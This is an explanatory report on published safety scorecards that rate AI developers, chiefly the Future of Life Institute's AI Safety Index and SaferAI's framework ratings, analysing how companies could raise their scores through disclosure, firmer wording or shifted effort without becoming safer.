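# Public safety scorecards of AI developers and the incentive to game ratings

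## What safety scorecards measure and how a rating can be gamed

A safety scorecard is a published rating that compares named AI developers, by grade, score or rank, on how well they manage the risks of their models. Several nonprofits and university groups produce one. The scorecards focus on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and cover, for example, how a company tests a model for dangerous abilities before release and who inside the company can stop a release. Raters have no right to inspect these companies. Most of what they know about a developer comes from documents the developer wrote, so a company can often raise its score by writing more, or writing differently, without becoming any safer.

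Alder and Birch are two invented AI developers. Four times a year, Alder's engineers rehearse discovering that a released model is helping someone make a pathogen, and they practise withdrawing the model from service. The first drill took six hours because the on-call list was out of date; the latest took forty minutes. Alder has published nothing about these drills. Birch has published a thirty-page policy that names an executive responsible for incidents, defines four levels of incident severity and commits the company to a drill every year, but Birch has never held one.

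A rater now grades both companies on incident response from public documents, giving one point each for a published plan, a named person in charge, defined severity levels and a commitment to hold drills. Birch gets four out of four and Alder gets zero. The rater has read the documents correctly, but if a model had to be withdrawn, the public would be better off if it were Alder's. The scorecard also gives both companies the wrong incentives. Alder could get all four points by paying someone to write for a week, while Birch would gain no points from holding its first drill because it already has the point for promising one.

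### The scorecards and who reads them

The broadest real scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, issues the index about twice a year. For the fourth edition, in July 2026, seven outside experts graded nine companies using evidence about 37 indicators, which are the individual items on which a rater judges an organisation. The institute still listed that edition as current in early December 2026.

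SaferAI, a risk-management nonprofit, has a narrower scorecard that rates the wording of safety frameworks, the policies in which developers set out how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their models. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI researchers Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. SaferAI last updated its public ratings in July 2026. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models has published since October 2023, measures how much developers disclose, not how safe they are.

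One researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, runs AI Lab Watch. He rebuilt it from scratch in 2025 and announced the new version in *i made a new safety scorecard*. In a copy of the announcement posted for discussion, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he wrote "I don't feel great about the numbers" and described the site as mostly a collection of information. A reader then asked why it displayed so many numbers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the last update was on September 15, 2025, so the scores are more than a year old and are now a historical record.

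Other efforts are newer and more specialised. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* mentions an April 2026 assessment from the University of California, Berkeley, of leading developers' risk management. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes a tracker that compares how models behave when they act as autonomous agents, so it assesses the models more than the companies' paperwork.

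Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that developers respond to public evaluation, particularly where reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. They also expect regulators to use ratings to check frameworks against the law, investors to judge their exposure, and business customers to see what liabilities they might inherit by building on a model. These are mostly expectations, and evidence that an investor or customer has acted on a grade is harder to find.

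The press cites these scorecards. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), led with the institute's finding that companies had weakened their commitments, and then gave the ranking. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, opened by describing the top-ranked developer as the world's safest and credited that judgement to independent experts. The experts had criticised that developer, giving it a C+ against absolute standards, but Krishan presented the result as a title, though with irony. First place is worth having even when the grade is poor, which affects how hard a company might try to get it.

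### Four kinds of evidence

A rater can draw on disclosures, commitments, practices and outcomes, which differ greatly in how hard they are to observe and to fake.

Disclosures are the information an organisation chooses or is required to publish, such as test results or the standing instructions it gives a model before any user input. A rater can gather them through desk research. Lying in a published document carries some risk, since employees may know the truth and may reveal it, but leaving something out carries almost none. Disclosures are therefore more likely to mislead by omission than by falsehood, and a rater who finds nothing cannot tell why the information is missing. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that its own index has difficulty separating poor transparency from poor strategy and implementation, because companies control what they disclose.

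A commitment is a published statement of what an organisation will do. It is just as easy to observe, and easier to fake, because nobody can show that a promise is false on the day a company makes it. The company faces consequences only later, and only if somebody holds it to its word. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear. Vague wording makes consequences even less likely. Most of the frameworks they studied contain phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" at the points that matter most, including whether to pause development. A company can also revise the promise. The Future of Life Institute reported in 2026 that four leading developers had weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally.

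Practices, such as Alder's drills, are what an organisation does, whether or not it publishes anything about them. To observe a practice, someone has to be present, interview staff or read internal records, and each of these takes money and the company's permission. Practices are also hard to fake, at least in front of an observer who arrives unannounced and knows the work, because staging a convincing drill more or less requires holding one.

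How well a score reflects a developer's practices depends heavily on how the rater learned of them. The Future of Life Institute says that its risk assessment grades concern "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", which is a sensible aim. But it learns about those assessments largely from the developers' own reports, supplemented by a survey that the developers fill in. It cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. An indicator of practice can therefore rely on disclosure as evidence and have the same weaknesses as an indicator of disclosure. The institute cannot grade some practices at all, such as how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely reveal this.

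Outcomes are what results from the practice, such as incidents, deaths or the behaviour of a model under test. Anyone with the skill and the computing budget can test a publicly sold model without its developer's permission, so test results are the only evidence that is both fairly cheap to collect and outside the developer's direct control. A developer can still train a model to do well on a well-known test. Incidents are harder to use because the disasters that worry raters most are rare or have never happened, which makes a clean record weak evidence. Incident counts also depend on the number of users, so a company with a billion users will see more incidents than a careless one with a thousand. The Future of Life Institute treats good results on standard safety tests as a minimum, and its reviewers noted that serious harms to users had occurred alongside strong test scores.

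### Six ways a score can rise

A developer's score can improve from one year to the next for at least six reasons, and a reader who sees only the two scores cannot tell which ones apply.

The best case is real improvement. Birch holds drills, finds the gaps in its plan and fixes them. Birch gets no credit for this under the rater's four questions, so its rating would rise only if the scorecard had an indicator that counted drills held rather than promises to hold them.

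The second is fuller disclosure of what a company already does. Alder writes up its drills, and its score rises from zero to four. This is presentation, meaning effort that changes what a rater sees without changing the practice behind it. Presentation is not always gaming, which means raising a score without improving what the rater set out to measure. A transparency index sets out to measure disclosure, so fuller disclosure earns the higher score. Even on a safety scorecard, Alder's old score was wrong and its new one is closer to the truth. Publication can also improve practice, since outsiders may spot a flaw in the drills and a company will find it awkward to stop drills it has described in public. Disclosure misleads when it is selective, for example if Alder publishes the forty-minute drill and withholds the six-hour one, or when readers take the higher score as a sign that Alder has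 become safer over the year.

Rewording a policy takes even less effort. A hypothetical third developer, Cedar, earns half a point for a policy that says only that it "may" hold drills. Cedar changes "may" to "will" and gets the full point. The change matters if Cedar then holds the drills, or if a court or regulator could make it do so. Otherwise, Cedar has gained half a point only by changing the wording.

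A fourth way to game a rating is to shift effort from unrated work to rated work. This changes the company's practice, possibly for the worse. Birch could move two engineers from ungraded work on protecting its models against theft to graded work on documenting its standing instructions. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount the findings of the British researchers Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood on English hospitals in the 2000s, when the government set targets for waiting times in emergency departments. Some hospitals cancelled scheduled operations to move staff to the emergency department. Emergency patients did wait less, but the waiting-time figure did not count the people whose operations were cancelled.

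An organisation can also raise its rating by changing who or what is counted, without changing even the work being rated. Some of the same hospitals kept patients queuing in ambulances, or put stretchers in hallways and called them beds. An AI developer could do something similar, because it largely decides which of its models fall under its safety framework and whether months of use by its own staff count as "deployment".

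The last form of gaming is false reporting. Thomas and Uminsky cite scandals in several American states where teachers and principals altered pupils' test answers or scores after officials began to judge teachers by test scores. In the English case, official figures showed that 90% of emergency patients were seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they were. Faulty memory might explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it. Nobody would have known about the gap without the survey, which the hospitals did not control.

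### Goodhart's law, Campbell's law and ordinary error

Two well-known generalisations describe what happens to a measure when people have reason to influence it. Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s several central banks tried to control inflation by steering monetary quantities that had moved steadily with it. According to Thomas and Uminsky, the relationship broke down in most cases once it became a target. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote about the British experience in *Problems of monetary management* (1975). His original wording, quoted in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), was that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for ...". The better-known version, that a measure which becomes a target stops being a good measure, came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's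 law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) traces it to Keith Hoskin and to Marilyn Strathern, who made it popular.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the law concerns real regularities, not spurious correlations, and that these regularities depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected. Before anyone graded safety policies, a developer with a long and careful policy very likely had more people working on safety, because hardly any other developers had a reason to write one. Grades give developers another reason, so such a policy becomes weaker evidence of how many people work on safety.

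If two experts read Birch's policy and one gives it a B and the other a D, the disagreement is ordinary measurement noise. It is about as large whether or not the grade has consequences for Birch, and a rater can reduce it by averaging more experts' grades, as the Future of Life Institute does. Averaging does not correct the error caused by Birch's missing drills, because seven experts who read the same polished chapter will all be wrong in the same direction. That error will grow as Birch learns what the experts like.

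When scores contain random error, the top scorer's rating will tend to overstate its performance even if no company has tried to game anything, because picking the highest score partly selects for luck. Manheim and Garrabrant class this effect as one variety of Goodhart's law and deliberate gaming as another. Pressure to raise scores does not always do harm. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a score as the goal plus a discrepancy and prove that, under some assumptions about how the two vary, selecting for ever higher scores still brings more of the goal, while under others it reduces the goal towards its minimum.

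Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated in the mid-1970s, holds that the more heavily people rely on a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it and the more likely it is to distort the social processes it was meant to monitor. Corruption is therefore a matter of degree and rises with the stakes. In Chicago, people distrusted the vote count, which had elaborate protections, and trusted the census, which had few. Campbell thought they were right, because jobs, money and power had long depended on votes and very little had depended on the census. His point about distorting social processes goes beyond Goodhart's sentence. Where officials judged police departments by the share of crimes solved, a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to a string of other burglaries, some of which he had probably not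 committed, so the measure corrupted sentencing as well as the statistic.

The 2018 online repost *goodharts law*, which appears to be Goodhart's own later account, says that authorities who have set a target often want to show that it has been met, and may hold back when they see the regulated party manipulating the result. A regulator that adopted a safety score as its target would have the same motive to let Birch's four out of four stand.

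## The AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute published its first AI Safety Index in late 2024 and its fourth in July 2026. The latest edition covers nine developers: five American-owned (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI), three Chinese (Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek) and one French (Mistral). The institute chose them mainly from a public leaderboard of model performance and made sure to include at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia.

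### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence and outside experts grade it. For each of 37 indicators, staff looked up what every company had published and what journalists, courts and other researchers had reported. They also sent the companies a survey of 35 questions, mostly multiple choice, about matters few developers publish, such as how they handle whistleblowers. Five of the nine companies replied. Staff then compiled everything they had collected by June 3, 2026 into grading sheets that show the nine companies side by side on every indicator.

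Seven reviewers, most of them university researchers in AI or its governance, read the sheets and gave each company a letter grade in each of six domains, though not every reviewer graded every domain. Reviewers grade each domain as a whole rather than scoring its indicators separately. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so a reviewer who reads evidence on the ten Information Sharing indicators may base the grade on just two of them. The institute does supply a grading scale, on which an A in Risk Assessment, for example, means state-of-the-art tests with independent review, and a D means fragmented tests with no outside review.

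The rest is arithmetic. An A counts as 4.0, a B as 3.0, a C as 2.0, a D as 1.0 and an F as zero, and a plus or minus moves the figure by 0.3. The average of the reviewers' figures is the domain score, and the average of the six domain scores is the overall score. Anthropic's six letters were C+, B-, B-, D+, B and B+, which would give

(2.3 + 2.7 + 2.7 + 1.3 + 3.0 + 3.3) / 6 = 2.55

The published score of 2.66 differs from what the letter grades imply because the letters round down. A domain average of 2.6 appears as a C+, just as 2.3 does. Overall grades follow the same rule, so OpenAI's 2.28 earns a C. The results table shows that grade, but the text of the same document gives the company a C+.

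Each domain counts for a sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If reviewers weighted the indicators within each domain evenly, each of the four in Governance and Accountability would be worth 1/24 of the total, and each of the ten in Information Sharing would be worth 1/60.

### Scores since 2024

| Developer | Grade, July 2026 | Score, July 2026 | Score, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
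| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | 2.67 |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | 2.31 |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | 2.08 |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | 1.10 |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | 1.12 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | 1.02 |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | not rated |

Anthropic has come first in all four editions of the index. In the first edition, which covered six companies, Anthropic got a C, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a D+, and Meta failed. All four have better grades now, but the three leaders made their gains before December 2025. Since then, Meta has risen and the other seven companies that appear in both the December 2025 edition and the latest one have fallen.

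The leading companies' scores fell too little to mean much. OpenAI went from a C+ to a C because its score fell by 0.03 and crossed a boundary. Similarly small changes can reverse the order of neighbouring companies in the table. If one of four reviewers grading a domain chose a D+ over a D, the company's overall score would rise by 0.3 / (4 × 6), or about 0.013, which is more than the gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

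xAI and DeepSeek each fell by more than half a point, which is harder to put down to one reviewer's mood. The domain letters in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) make it possible to see where xAI lost its points. It went from a C to a D in Information Sharing and from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability, and these two domains account for most of the fall. xAI had also stopped answering the survey, after replying for every earlier edition. It is tempting to connect the two, but Z.ai answered both times and still slipped from a C- to a D in Information Sharing, so the missing survey probably explains only part of xAI's decline.

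Meta climbed from sixth place to fourth with better grades for risk assessment, its safety framework, governance and information sharing. But it fell from a D+ to a D- in Current Harms, the only domain meant to cover demonstrated outcomes. The institute had just added indicators on incidents and military use to that domain, so the lower grade may be due more to the new indicators than to new harms. The institute had no results for Muse Spark, Meta's most capable model, on the domain's four safety benchmarks, so it ranked Meta higher with very little test evidence about how the model behaves.

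### What the 37 indicators measure

Of the 37 indicators, seven concern disclosures, eleven commitments, fourteen practices and five outcomes.

| Domain | Disclosures | Commitments | Practices | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Current Harms | 0 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Existential Safety | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Governance and Accountability | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
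| Information Sharing | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 11 | 14 | 5 |

Some of these placements are debatable. The table lists company structure as a commitment because the indicator covers whether a company's legal documents bind it to put safety ahead of profit. It also lists incident reporting as a commitment, although that indicator covers both promises to report incidents and reports that companies have already made. Reclassifying either indicator would not change the totals much.

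Reviewers can check some of the fourteen practices without relying on the developer. Anyone can see whether a company has released its model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves and that let a user remove its safeguards. Lobbying and bounties for people who find flaws also leave public records. But the evidence for five practices comes mostly from the developer's own account: tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, independent review of the tests, outside testing before release, and monitoring of models inside the company. Counting these five with the disclosures and commitments, developers write most of the evidence for 23 of the 37 indicators.

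Weighting the domains equally reduces the share of outcomes further. If reviewers weighted indicators evenly within each domain, disclosures and commitments would make up about 51% of the overall score and outcomes about 9%. All five outcome indicators are in Current Harms, a domain that has four other indicators and counts for a sixth of the score. For example, Alibaba Cloud's model had the best result on HELM Safety, a Stanford benchmark of resistance to harmful requests, with 0.98 out of 1 against Anthropic's 0.96, but the company came sixth overall. It did worse on other benchmarks, so the ranking is not unreasonable, but a strong test result could do little to improve it.

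The Future of Life Institute compared what the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI say in public with how their companies behave commercially and lobby on legislation. It concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". This finding is in tension with the weight the institute's index gives to such commitments, which eleven of its indicators measure.

### Signatures, endorsements and the rater's own survey

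Half of the Information Sharing indicators are based on whether a company has signed, endorsed or filled in something. These are the easiest points to earn in the index, though some have more substance than others.

The most consequential signature is probably on the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with binding EU law, and it sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. Signing creates work for a company and exposes it to questions from a regulator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Mistral signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

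Seven of the nine companies have signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which developers announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. The central promise was to publish a safety framework, but two of the signatories, Z.ai and Mistral, have not published one. Companies without frameworks could also get some credit in the Safety Frameworks domain for having signed general commitments, so a signature could count twice. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as "generic and used only as a reference", and Mistral still got an F in that domain.

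A third indicator records whether a company has filed a report under a transparency scheme of the G7, the group of large advanced economies. Companies answer a questionnaire on seven areas of safety and governance, and their full answers are published online. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filed reports. The three Chinese companies did not, and the institute notes in the grading sheets that they are not based in a G7 country. China relies more on binding rules and less on voluntary pledges, so a list of voluntary schemes suits Western companies better. The institute gives reviewers a summary of Chinese law to help them allow for this, but lets them decide how much allowance to make.

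The oddest of the five indicators is whether a company has endorsed the October 2025 superintelligence statement. This open letter calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than humans, until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. When the institute defines the indicator, it describes the letter as having a broad coalition behind it but does not name the organiser. Elsewhere in the same document it calls the letter "the FLI's superintelligence statement", so it is grading companies on whether they support its own campaign.

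No company has endorsed the letter, though Peng Zhang, the chief executive of Z.ai, signed it, as did a handful of staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, none of them in corporate leadership. Zhang's signature seems to have done little for Z.ai's grade. Z.ai also answered the survey but still got a D in Information Sharing, the same grade as Alibaba Cloud, which did neither. The indicator is also a poor guide to safety, because a company far behind the frontier gives up nothing by calling for a ban on systems it cannot build, whereas a leading developer could hardly sign in good faith while trying to build one.

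Two neighbouring indicators also depend partly on whether a company shares the rater's views. One gives credit to leaders who speak publicly about catastrophic risk, and the other to companies that support safety legislation. Mistral came last overall, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings of extreme risk are often "distraction tactics" that help large companies lobby for rules to lock out smaller ones. Mensch may well be wrong about the risk, but Mistral's low grade in this domain partly reflects a disagreement with the institute. A customer who wants to know how carefully Mistral tests its models might not realise this.

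The fifth indicator is whether the company answered the institute's survey. Cumming (2025) announced in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, that five leading companies had taken part for the first time, and called it "a win for transparency". Five answered again in 2026, with Meta in place of xAI. Companies have two reasons to answer, because a reply earns credit itself and supplies evidence for other indicators.

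Companies can also easily tell which survey answers reviewers would prefer, because many questions list the options from the weakest policy to the strongest. The institute does not always accept the selected answer as given. One question asked whether companies protect employees who take a serious concern to regulators, journalists or civil-society groups after internal channels fail. OpenAI selected the strongest protection but added a note that its policy specifically covers disclosures to government agencies that enforce the law. That leaves out journalists, and the institute gave OpenAI five points out of ten on its item about responsible disclosure to the media.

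### What a better disclosure grade would do for xAI

xAI scored 0.65 overall, with a D in Information Sharing. Suppose that grade rose to a B and nothing else changed. A D counts as 1.0 and a B as 3.0, and the domain is a sixth of the total:

(3.0 - 1.0) / 6 = 0.33, and 0.65 + 0.33 = 0.98

xAI would pass Z.ai at 0.88 and Alibaba Cloud at 0.87, rise from seventh place to fifth, and exchange its F for a D-. Because the published letters round down, the true gain could be anything from about 0.28 to 0.38, but xAI would overtake both companies at either end of that range.

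xAI could meet much of the standard for a B without running another test, hiring another safety researcher or changing how its chatbot, Grok, behaves. To earn a B, a company must share clear information on key aspects of safety and governance, engage with outside processes and publicly support most safety initiatives. xAI could answer the survey, file a G7 report, sign the rest of the EU code and publish a document describing how it wants its models to behave. It already posts Grok's standing instructions online, but had last updated them in December 2025. It would also have to take positions on safety bills, since it has been silent on most of them.

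No company rose two full letters in this domain between the last two editions. Google DeepMind came closest, going from a C to a B-. Returning to the C it held in December 2025 would add about 0.17 to xAI's overall score, enough to lift it out of the failing grades but not past Alibaba Cloud. Outsiders could also check Grok's behaviour against the published description. xAI would gain exactly as much overall from a two-letter rise in this domain as from going from an F to a C in Current Harms, where reviewers criticised it over reports that people had used Grok to produce sexual images of minors. Fixing that problem takes engineers and may drive away users.

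The Future of Life Institute's website introduces its recommendations as ways for companies to "improve their future scores with relatively modest effort", which is an unusual offer from a rater. Some of the recommendations would take little effort. The institute tells Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral to publish a full safety framework, which each could do without following it. Other recommendations would take much more effort. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind to submit to independent audit.

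### Whistleblowing, on paper and in practice

Three of the index's indicators cover whistleblowing. They assess whether a company's whistleblowing policy is public, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. Because the indicators use different kinds of evidence, comparing them is a useful way to test whether a company's practice matches its policy.

Only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a full whistleblowing policy. To judge quality, the Future of Life Institute scored every company from 0 to 10 on 29 items, most of which it took from an international standard, business guidelines and an EU directive. The items include whether employees can report anonymously, how quickly someone must acknowledge a report, and whether the policy protects people who report a breach of the company's safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta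 4.7. xAI averaged 1.0, and no other company got more than 0.5.

Google's score of 5.6 is based on its survey answers because it has not published its policy. Outsiders cannot check those answers, yet they earned slightly more than a policy that anyone can read. xAI's 1.0 also comes from answers, which it gave for the previous edition. OpenAI objected to the checklist approach. When asked in the survey which forms of retaliation its policy explicitly prohibits, it replied that dismissal, demotion and pay cuts already count as retaliation under the law, however the question is worded, and that its policy covers them all. The institute gave OpenAI full marks on that item, and the objection is fair because a policy can protect people without listing every form of retaliation.

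All nine companies scored zero on measuring whether their reporting system works, for instance by tracking how many people who report a problem later suffer retaliation. They also scored zero on having an outside body certify the system. These two items would have tied the written policy most closely to what happens to employees.

Meta's record conflicts with its whistleblowing policy. Meta says that the policy covers safety concerns, pressure to suppress them and misleading statements to regulators, and that it protects former employees. It averaged 8 out of 10 on the four items specific to AI safety. Meanwhile, Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book and exposes her to a $50,000 fine for each breach. The quality score partly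 reflects this, because Meta got zero on the item for explicitly stating that such agreements cannot stop safety-related whistleblowing.

Reviewers considered Meta's record as well as its policy. They wrote that Meta's enforcement of the agreement and other attempts to suppress dissent had lowered its grade, and gave it a D+ in Governance and Accountability, compared with a C- for Google DeepMind and a C for OpenAI. It is impossible to tell how much the record lowered Meta's grade, because the domain also covers corporate structure and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. The D+ was higher than the D Meta received in December 2025, before it answered the survey, even though the dispute with Wynn-Williams was still going on.

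Meta also finished well above DeepSeek and Z.ai, which got an F. Neither of those companies has published a policy, and neither has any reported case of retaliation. Reviewers disagreed about how to interpret the lack of reported cases. It could mean that nobody retaliated, that nobody dared to complain, or that no journalist was in a position to hear about it. Meta's higher grade is defensible, since its employees at least have a policy to invoke, but it places a company with documented suppression of dissent above two with none reported.

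Records are also flawed as evidence. The sheet on Google includes the case of a sales employee who told a London tribunal that the company had punished her for reporting a manager. The case had nothing to do with AI safety, and the sheet notes that a judge later dismissed all her claims. Large companies in countries with an active press and employment tribunals will have more entries of this kind.

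### The safety-washing objection

One reviewer on the institute's own panel complained that companies define dangerous capabilities too narrowly and do not explain how they chose which risks to test. The institute connects this with "safety-washing", in which companies promote their products as safer than the alternatives although the differences are marginal for the largest risks. The same criticism applies to a ranking of developers, because the institute cannot rule out that the top-ranked company earned part of its lead by describing its work better. The institute calls its inability to verify companies' claims a significant limitation, given the stakes.

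The panel's discretion is probably the index's best defence against safety that exists only on paper. A formula would have to give Mistral its point for signing the Seoul commitments, whereas a reviewer can notice that Mistral never published the framework it promised. Developers also cannot tell which indicator influenced a reviewer, so they have a harder time targeting particular items. The same secrecy prevents outsiders from recomputing a domain grade from the evidence, or telling whether the reviewer who marked Meta down for silencing a critic would treat another company the same way. The institute concedes that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with consistency.

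The new indicator on major incidents includes evidence that developers would rather not supply. Reviewers cited wrongful-death lawsuits against OpenAI and Google, and a $375 million jury finding against Meta over children's safety. A developer cannot remove a jury verdict by rewriting its policies. But this is one of 37 indicators, and much of its evidence consists of allegations that courts have not yet decided.

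Absolute standards also help. Reviewers grade against a written scale rather than on a curve, so the best company in a weak field does not automatically get an A, and no company has yet scored above a C+. Some news coverage conveys these low grades to the public. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported both Anthropic's first place and the industry's overall failings. After the previous edition, the headline of Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) drew attention to the very low grades of Meta, DeepSeek and xAI. A demanding scale makes a high rank less flattering, but it does not stop a company from climbing by disclosure alone, as xAI could.

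The institute can also argue that the index reveals information that would otherwise stay private. It publishes survey answers in full, and some of the information in them is hard to find elsewhere. In 2026, for instance, Meta reported that it was developing a channel for staff to anonymously report breaches of its safety framework. It is unclear how much credit the index deserves for the channel. Meta wrote that staff could also use it to report any "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in California's SB 53. That law requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel, so Meta would have had to build one even without the index.

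It is unclear whether the index rewards developers for disclosing unflattering information. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing of its model related to use of the model by its own staff, and it disclosed that the testing had finished only after a period of broad internal use. In response, the institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks before broad internal use. It made no similar recommendation to the other eight companies, which had disclosed nothing on the point. OpenAI may still have benefited overall, since the institute ranked it first in Risk Assessment and credited its wide range of tests and its work with outside testers.

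## SaferAI's ratings of the wording of safety frameworks

SaferAI rates only safety frameworks and is unusually open about its method. It publishes the weight of every criterion, whereas the AI Safety Index leaves the weights within a domain to its reviewers. For every score, SaferAI also publishes its reasoning and the passage it relied on, usually with a suggestion for improvement. Outsiders can therefore check any score, and a developer can estimate how many points a new sentence would earn.

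### How SaferAI scores a framework

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve developers that had published a framework after the Seoul summit. They adapted their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted dimensions. Risk identification covers which dangers a company looks for and how it thinks they could arise. Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept and which test results would show that a model exceeds that level. Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and monitoring. Risk governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

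SaferAI scores a framework 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% on each criterion. A framework gets 0% if it never mentions the subject, 50% if it covers the subject moderately well but leaves important gaps, and 100% if its coverage is exemplary. A company that writes "we may consider" an action scores lower than one that writes "we will". SaferAI's reason is that companies should use their frameworks to decide how they will respond to a danger before it appears, while staff, regulators and the public can still object.

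SaferAI's first edition, in 2024, also counted research papers and model cards, the documents in which developers describe a new model's tests and limits. It later dropped these because large companies publish more of them, and because a paper may describe an experiment that the company never repeated. The narrower scope makes the comparison fairer but leaves out some safety work. Anthropic published research in 2022 on open-ended searches for unknown risks, yet it scored 0% for identifying such risks because its framework does not mention these searches.

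SaferAI's scale is easy to misread. It defines a score of 100% partly with the words "Implementation is exemplary", although SaferAI's researchers read only the framework and cannot see what a company has implemented. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), which covered an earlier edition of the ratings, reported that 100% meant a company had implemented measures in an exemplary fashion. Its headline also referred to companies' practices, though SaferAI had scored their documents.

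### Results

| Developer | Governance | Treatment | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% | 33% |
| G42 | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% | 24% |
| Meta | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 12% | 27% | 22% | 21% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 28% | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| Amazon | 21% | 23% | 11% | 16% | 18% |
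| xAI | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% | 16% |
| Magic | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| Naver | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% | 8% |
| Median | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% | 18% |

No company reached 50% in any dimension. SaferAI deliberately set a high standard, borrowed from industries that have had decades to develop their methods, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it does a third of what it should. Some frameworks also had a different purpose. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an overview by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasise risks in particular domains and do not focus solely on catastrophes. Cohere explicitly leaves out the risk of AI acting autonomously, arguing that the research on it is immature. Its 8% partly reflects disagreement over whether to include that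 risk.

The worst gaps are in the most basic parts of a framework. Nine of the twelve companies scored 0% for identifying unknown risks, and none scored above 10%. No company states the risk it will accept as a probability combined with a severity, such as a one-in-a-million chance per year of a thousand deaths. Without such a figure, outsiders cannot tell whether a company's safeguards meet its own standard.

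### What a firmer sentence is worth

One of the governance criteria asks whether a company involves external auditors. It makes up half of the score for auditing, which is a fifth of governance, which is a quarter of the total:

0.50 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.025, or 2.5% of the overall score

Google DeepMind got 10% on this criterion. Its framework provides for "involving internal and external experts as needed" when a model approaches a dangerous level of capability. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, got 90% for committing to annual external audits of its compliance and to seeking outside advice on its tests and safeguards. Suppose Google replaced its clause with G42's and SaferAI gave it the same score:

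(90 - 10) × 0.025 = 2.0 percentage points

Google would rise from 20% to 22% and overtake Meta, which has 21%. It would gain the same two points whether it already commissions such audits without having promised them in writing or never hires an auditor. Its practice would stay the same in both cases, but the new score would be more accurate than the old one in the first case and less accurate in the second. SaferAI might give the promise less credit, since it gave Anthropic 75% for promising roughly annual reviews of procedure. At 75%, Google would gain 1.6 points.

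Companies can gain more points with less work on other criteria. SaferAI bases 5% of the total score on whether a company explains why it leaves out certain risks, and Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver all scored zero. An explanation as good as OpenAI's, which got 50%, would add 2.5 points to any of their scores. Writing one could also be useful, since someone at xAI who had to explain why the company leaves out the risk of AI manipulating people might find that there was no good reason.

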